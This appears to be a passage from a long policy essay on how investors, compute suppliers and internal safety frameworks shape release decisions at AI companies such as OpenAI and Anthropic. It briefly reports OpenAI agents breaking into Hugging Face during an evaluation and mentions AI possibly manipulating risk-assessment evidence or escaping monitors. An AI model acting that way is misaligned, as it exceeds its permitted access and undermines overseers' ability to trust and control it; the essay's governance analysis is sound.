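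OpenAI accepted similar conditions in two financing rounds, although these conditions concerned its structure, not a release. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 it agreed to a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. The first $10 billion was due within weeks and the rest around the end of the year, but SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December.

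OpenAI restructured that October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. The change was worth a great deal to investors because it removed the cap on their returns. The old structure reportedly limited Microsoft's profits to $92 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report. After the restructuring, Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026).

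The investors did not get control of the board, however. OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit stop controlling the business. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and SoftBank paid anyway. The conditions probably sped up the restructuring. But OpenAI's executives also wanted a structure that made it easier to raise money, so they might have done much the same without a deadline.

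Anthropic's partners also attach conditions to their money. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion provided immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Fortune. Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each depending on how much computing capacity Anthropic has in place, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The chip maker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. These conditions all reward growth. Anthropic could miss a revenue target if it delayed a model, and careful safety testing would not help it meet any of the conditions.

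Anthropic can now afford to miss one. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. It expects to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its contractual commitments for the year from October 2026 come to about $70.7 billion. Dividing the combined $248 billion by those commitments, as in the invented case, gives about three and a half years, before counting revenue or other costs. In the share sales, Google and AMD together bought $12.5 billion of shares outright, replacing funding that Anthropic would have had to meet conditions to receive.

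### A few suppliers of computing power

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations have to heed whoever controls the resources they need to survive. An outsider can have this influence without holding any votes. Its strength depends on how important the resource is, how freely the outsider can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are.

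Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026 and says that customer demand consistently exceeds what it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. AI developers also have few suppliers to choose from. Anthropic lists agreements with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX. Amazon, Google and SpaceX are also its rivals, since Amazon and Google have their own AI models and SpaceX owns xAI.

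Suppliers have the most freedom before they sign a contract, because afterwards they have to deliver. Anthropic has therefore signed long contracts, but these oblige it to pay as well. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion between them, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All three are also shareholders:

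| Partner | Least that Anthropic must spend | Stake after the share sales | Funding that still depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 13.4% | $10 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 14.6% | Up to $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Not disclosed | None reported |

Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than it promised, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach. Anthropic's customers have made no such promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

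These bills make it more expensive to hold back a model. Over the coming year, Anthropic owes an average of about $12 billion every two months, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, whether or not it releases a new model. A two-month delay would cost it far less than that, because it would still earn revenue from its older models. But the bills will grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. It needs to sell much more, and better models are the obvious way to do that.

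Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their clients, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three could favour their own AI models.

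The suppliers need Anthropic too. Amazon has built a data centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, and if it cut Anthropic off, it would hurt a very large customer and the value of its own shares. But it might still lose less than Anthropic would. According to internal documents that FTC staff reviewed, one cloud company expected to resell, or use itself, any infrastructure it built for its AI partner. A developer that lost a data centre during a chip shortage would struggle to replace it.

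### What partners can demand without votes

The FTC's staff report is the best guide to the terms of these partnerships, because the commission ordered the companies to hand over documents. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, mostly as they stood in September 2024. The staff blacked out many details and often did not say which company had which right. They found that at least one cloud company could advise or consult its AI partner, and at least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions. More than one could test its partner's technology or use it commercially.

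One of these rights directly affected releases. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold itself, so it could not sell a new model directly before launching it on the partner's cloud. In the two-week case, a partner with this right would know about the release early and could perhaps delay it by not being ready. The right determines where and in what order a model goes on sale, but the developer still decides whether to sell it. FTC staff also noted that partners differed in how much they had used their rights.

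The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships to see whether any amounted to a merger. The lowest level of control in British merger law is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without dictating it. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it. In November 2024 it found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. It had closed its Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply. It made these decisions before Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of Google and Amazon, and it might now see those partnerships differently.

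Microsoft, for its part, has given up some of its rights over OpenAI. These are the main terms since April 2026:

- **Cloud:** OpenAI's products launch first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI may sell all its products on other clouds too.
- **Technology:** Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it no longer has an exclusive licence.
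- **Revenue:** OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. The share is 20%, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

None of the announced terms gives Microsoft a say over whether OpenAI trains or releases a model. But the announcement leaves open whether the licence covers a model that OpenAI's safety committee has refused to release.

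OpenAI reduced Microsoft's power over it partly by finding another supplier. Early in 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Microsoft considered suing both companies for infringing its exclusive rights, according to press reports cited by Quartz (2026), but Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership instead. Pfeffer and Salancik described this tactic, in which organisations seek alternative sources to avoid depending on a single one.

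A partner can also apply pressure beyond its contractual rights. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it could offer jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him.

### The suppliers that bought Anthropic's shares

In November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, which is owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, while Micron and TSMC make memory and chips for the whole industry. The shares they bought carry no vote on general matters.

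Broadcom's position shows that a supplier has little need for votes. It supplies computing equipment that Anthropic rents, has offered to lend Anthropic money towards the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. According to Rijo, the loans would be $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. Anthropic would add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash as it fell due, so each dollar borrowed would grow to about $1.54 in five years.

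If Anthropic borrowed heavily and its sales then disappointed, Broadcom might gain the kind of control that Aghion and Bolton described, because a lender's rights take effect when the borrower cannot pay. Zinner reports that the suppliers' contracts cover what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

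### Can investors force a decision?

Even if all of this is true, investors may not control what AI companies do. Amazon has neither a seat on Anthropic's board nor an observer at its meetings. Anthropic's contract with Google caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune. None of the suppliers' known rights gives them a say in whether to release a model. Amazon and Google also have mixed interests. They earn money from reselling Claude, so they would lose sales if a release were delayed, but both have competing models and might not mind the delay.

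Investors may not need to force anything, however, because executives know they will have to raise money or order chips again and can guess what would put the next investor off. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered. This influence is very hard to detect because nobody has to make a threat. It should be weakest at a company with plenty of cash, several competing suppliers and founders whom shareholders can't remove. Anthropic now has all of these, so its leaders have more room to disappoint investors than they had a few years ago.

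### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic has already refused one very powerful customer, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The department began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. In September it insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

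The department wanted those two removed as well, arguing that a private supplier should not dictate how the military uses what it buys. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

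In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. Governments had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The order required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

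Anthropic could have borne the loss of the $200 million contract, which was worth little more than 1% of what it earned in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon's security risk label did more damage. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The damage could have been worse, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the American military. If they had cut every tie with Anthropic, it would have lost most of its computing power and about half its sales.

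In April, weeks after the government applied the label, Amazon signed a larger computing deal with Anthropic, and Google promised the company up to $40 billion.

The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, and did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

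Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

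The dispute is good evidence that an AI company's leaders can put a principle ahead of a lot of revenue, and that their investors won't necessarily stop them. It is weaker evidence about the two-week case, because the department was a customer and had no power over Anthropic's funding. Anthropic was also defending limits on how a customer could use its models, which is different from delaying a model that every customer is waiting for. If Amazon or Google had made the same demand, Anthropic would have risked the money and chips for its next model by refusing.

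Anthropic's chief executive refused the department's terms. Many of the company's safety staff probably agreed with him, but if he had accepted the terms, they could only have argued with him or left.

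## Who decides inside the company whether a model is trained or released?

Dario Amodei could refuse the Department of War's terms because the decision was his. More people take part in decisions about models, but senior executives still make them, after safety staff run tests and recommend what to do. Each company sets out the steps in its safety framework. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly use them to hold developers to account. But the companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them.

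### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

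A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower work first, such as testing by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
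4. The group recommends a release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group can't delay a release by withholding its advice. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders may decide without that advice, and the group has no power to "filibuster". In the two-week case, suppose the group wants three weeks to investigate the break-in at the simulated hospital. The chief executive could wait for the answer, or judge the existing safeguards good enough and release the model on the 15th.

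OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair, who settles disagreements among them. At the end of the year, the leaders could replace a member who often recommended delays, without firing anyone.

The group does have some formal power. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If product managers in the two-week case called the new model a minor update, the group could insist on the full process, but not on a particular result. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. They get no vote, but six engineers thinking of resigning could at least find out what the group had advised.

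The board's access to information seems to have weakened. Under the framework's first version, from 2023, the group was to send its reports to the company's leaders and the board at the same time, according to *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but directors who have to ask for a report must first suspect that it contains something important.

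### Training and internal use

These rules focus on releases, but a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

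Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about both developing and deploying models.

The main claim of a safety case might be that a model won't attack outside computers during training. Three narrower claims, each based on particular tests, could support it: the model has no live internet access, monitors would notice an attempt to escape, and the model can't carry out a complete attack on its own. The hospital finding would disprove the third claim, and the company would then have to show that the other two were enough.

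Requiring a sound safety case before the company can go ahead would help the researcher by shifting the burden of proof. Normally she must convince the chief executive that the model is dangerous. Under this requirement, she only has to find a serious flaw in the safety case, and the people who want to continue must fix it. However, someone still has to judge whether the fix is good enough. If the chief executive can approve the safety case alone, the chief executive still makes the final decision.

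In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules for them. It doubted it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in isolated computer systems; internal deployment, in which employees use it for their work; and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage. Under this system, the researcher in the two-week case could have raised her finding earlier, before the company had promised the model to customers.

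OpenAI does not specify who carries out these reviews. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, but does not guarantee that either body will look at every determination. If research managers review their own models, the new stages will restrain them much less than if safety staff do the reviews.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and risk reports

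Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive with no obvious counterpart at OpenAI, whose job is to make sure the company carries out its safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as archived in May 2025, committed the company to keeping this post and gave staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously. Under that version, the safety teams' findings went to the chief executive and the officer, who together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

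An officer whose agreement the chief executive needs has something close to a veto. Anthropic has given this job to two of its founders. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and both are among the seven people who share control of the company. A founder can object to a release with little fear of dismissal, which is an advantage over an ordinary head of safety. But Kaplan was also chief science officer and owned a large stake in Anthropic, so he had to weigh many of the same considerations as the chief executive.

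Since February 2026, the central document has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, requires the report to cover all the company's public models, as well as internal models that could pose significant extra risks, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. In the report, Anthropic must explain the dangers, the safeguards and why it believes the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

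According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's management needs both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its Risk Report if its decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much Anthropic's model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create. The trust's shares do not give it this power over models. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve its choice of reviewers, and it promised them regular briefings.

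These rights could matter a great deal when Anthropic wants to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably still approve ordinary releases.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to making a safety case a condition of release. When a model reaches a critical capability level, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. These bodies include councils of senior staff, so the decision is more collective than at OpenAI, but it stays within the company.

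Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), researchers and other reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team decides whether to approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes named people responsible for particular risks but is less specific about who approves a release.

The table shows the position at each company, using its published rules where they exist and its ordinary chain of command where they don't.

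| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can appeal | Who can rewrite the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and preparedness staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody formally; staff can report breaches | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Safety and evaluation staff | The same staff | Probably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the trust where marginal risk is part of the argument | Nobody formally; staff can report breaches | Board, after consulting the trust |
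| Google DeepMind | Safety and evaluation staff | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Probably Google's top executives | No published right | Company leaders |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Those teams and other reviewers | Leadership team | Chief executive | No published right | Company leaders |
| xAI | Technical staff | People responsible for each risk | Probably top executives | Elon Musk | No published right | Company leaders |

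None of the five companies has published a rule that lets a researcher who disagrees with a release decision make someone reconsider it. Being able to report a breach is not a substitute, because a chief executive can make a bad decision without breaking any rule.

### Who can rewrite the rules?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide, as they do for a release. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Several safety officials, including the head of preparedness, may propose changes to it, but the legal department determines which changes are required. OpenAI shows important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval, and publishes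 its reasons for them within 30 days. The committee might be able to block a change under the agreement with California's attorney general.

The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Meanwhile, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical. The threshold may well have helped those who wanted a pause,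 but OpenAI also wrote the conditions for ending it.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a 2023 pledge to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Conditions for halting were normal when it made the pledge. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in all three policies it compared.

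The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against helping amateurs make biological weapons. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how employees may use a model, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and will publicly grade itself on them.

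Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Every developer adds to the public's overall risk. If Anthropic stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and make them safer. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards the most capable future models will need, so developers should have to make a strong argument that a model is safe instead of following a fixed list of requirements.

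One objection is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when pausing puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage. Transformer headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use Anthropic's argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It would prefer third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough, and it keeps some commitments that apply if it is confident that its main competitors are following the same standards.

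OpenAI's framework also takes less careful rivals into account, but its conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's reasoning also covers rivals who haven't gone ahead yet but might.

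The pledge had given Anthropic's safety staff power. If their tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, the policy required the company to stop, and nobody had to persuade the chief executive that stopping was worth the money. Under version 3.0, the same finding is one consideration in a judgement about risks, benefits and competitors, and executives know more than safety staff about the last two.

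The loss is smaller than it looks, because executives decided whether a model had crossed the old thresholds and the board could change the policy at any time, as this episode showed. The Risk Reports may also help safety staff by making executives put their reasons in writing. Anthropic can still choose to pause, though that is different from being obliged to pause by a test result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

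The policy has continued to change. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

### Why executives keep the last word

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. A chief executive who has the right to decide but knows nothing about the matter will often approve whatever an expert proposes. The expert then has real authority without formal authority.

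Their model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and an expert. Each tries to find out which course of action is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the expert with probability e, independently of each other. There are three possible outcomes:

- The superior is informed and follows her own view. This happens with probability E.
- The superior is uninformed but the expert is informed, so the superior accepts the expert's proposal. The probability is (1 − E)e.
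- Neither is informed, and they do nothing. The probability is (1 − E)(1 − e).

In the second case, the superior accepts the proposal because the expert's interests overlap enough with the superior's that the expert's choice is, on average, better than doing nothing.

Suppose the superior is a chief executive and the expert is the head of safety. These invented numbers show how the result depends on what each of them knows:

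| Situation | E | e | Executive's view settles it | Expert's view settles it | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive studies the release closely | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Chief executive is busy with other decisions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Chief executive is busy and the safety team lacks time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 48% |

The head of safety has the same title and formal power in all three rows, but she has the most influence when she has had time to investigate and the chief executive hasn't. That probably describes most minor releases, since a company can't expect its chief executive to study every test when it releases models often. Major new models get far more of the chief executive's attention, so experts may have less say over them than over minor releases.

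A chief executive's own beliefs about AI matter most in the decisions that he or she examines personally. To continue the example, suppose a worried chief executive who has studied the question agrees with the head of safety 90% of the time, and an unworried one 30% of the time. If the chief executive studies the release closely, the head of safety gets the decision she wants 90% of the time from the worried one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.18) and 42% of the time from the unworried one (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.18). If the chief executive is busy, the figures are 90% and 78%.

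Aghion and Tirole also explain why a superior might give up formal authority. People work harder to learn something if it is likely to affect the outcome. In a simple version, suppose the expert's chance of success, e, equals the probability that the superior will be uninformed, 1 − E. With a busy chief executive, e is 0.8 and the expert's view settles the matter 64% of the time. With an attentive one, e falls to 0.2 and her view settles it 4% of the time. If the expert had the right to decide, her finding would count whether or not the chief executive had a view, so she would have more reason to look for problems.

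The superior has to weigh that extra effort against the loss of control. An executive who keeps the last word loses little when she is uninformed, because she can still follow the expert's advice, and she can overrule the expert when she is informed and they disagree. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter much more to the subordinate than to themselves, or decisions where they trust the subordinate to want the same outcome. OpenAI's rules fit this pattern. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model, which executives lose little by delegating, while the chief executive keeps the release decision, which may be worth billions of dollars.

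### What the model leaves out

The theory includes only one expert, but a chief executive hears from several. The head of sales also has a well-informed view about the 15th and can support it with signed contracts. A chief executive who doesn't understand the hospital test has to choose between two advisers.

Who counts as informed is also less clear than the theory implies. A chief executive may read the whole report and conclude that a simulated hospital is easier to attack than a real one, while the researcher concludes the opposite, and both would consider themselves informed. Formal power matters more in these disputes than the formula implies, because an executive who is confident but mistaken won't defer to anyone.

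Executives also choose their experts. If OpenAI's leaders appoint like-minded people to the Safety Advisory Group, they will accept its advice more often, but this would be poor evidence of the group's influence. The theory also leaves out harm to people outside the company. It predicts whose view will win, which may not be the best one for the hospital's patients.

The experts may also know less than they think. Anthropic warns in its policy that very capable AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The value of e could then fall without anyone noticing.

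The assumption that nothing happens when neither person is informed fits AI companies worst. In the two-week case, the company has already set a date, so the model is released on the 15th unless someone learns enough to object. If the safety team didn't have enough time, the model would therefore be released by default in nearly half of cases, as in the third row of the table. A rule requiring an adequate safety case before every release would reverse this default, because the model would stay inside the company until someone had produced one.

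## Do safety teams get the people, computing power and time they need?

A rule that a model can't be released until someone has argued that it is safe helps safety staff only if they can check that argument properly. To do so, they need enough colleagues, computing power and time before the deadline, and someone else usually decides how much of each they get. A chief executive who never overrules the safety team can still weaken it by giving it too few resources, and outsiders are much less likely to notice this than an overruled decision.

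### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said it was dedicating to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

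OpenAI's safety team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to Kahn (2024), who spoke to six people familiar with its work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It received a much smaller amount in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

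OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or shares. They also disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman came back, but Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the team had struggled to get chips from the beginning.

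The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem as a whole. It called the new team its "chief" bet but expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the computing power those teams used too.

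The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. Suppose its capacity grew at the same rate, starting from 100 units a year:

| Year after the promise | OpenAI's total | Safety's share at 20 units a year | Safety's share at 5 units a year |
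|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise with 2% of its computing power over the four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained.

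Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. An executive with that view could have refused the team's requests without being careless about safety, but then it's hard to see why OpenAI made the promise.

### Later closures and mergers

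OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, in the autumn of 2024. According to the news site NeuronFeed, former team member Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had focused on research when she joined in 2021 and had become more like a product business.

In early 2026 OpenAI also broke up its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety work. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

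In July 2026, OpenAI changed who oversees the people who test its models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired, notes that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years.

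A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree separate leaders inside existing teams now handle biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together, although Jain could presumably do that herself.

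The merger could help the researcher in the two-week case by bringing her closer to the people training the model, who can fix a problem early. But her finding must pass through an executive who is responsible for both research and safety. If that executive settles a conflict between the two herself, the chief executive may never learn about it.

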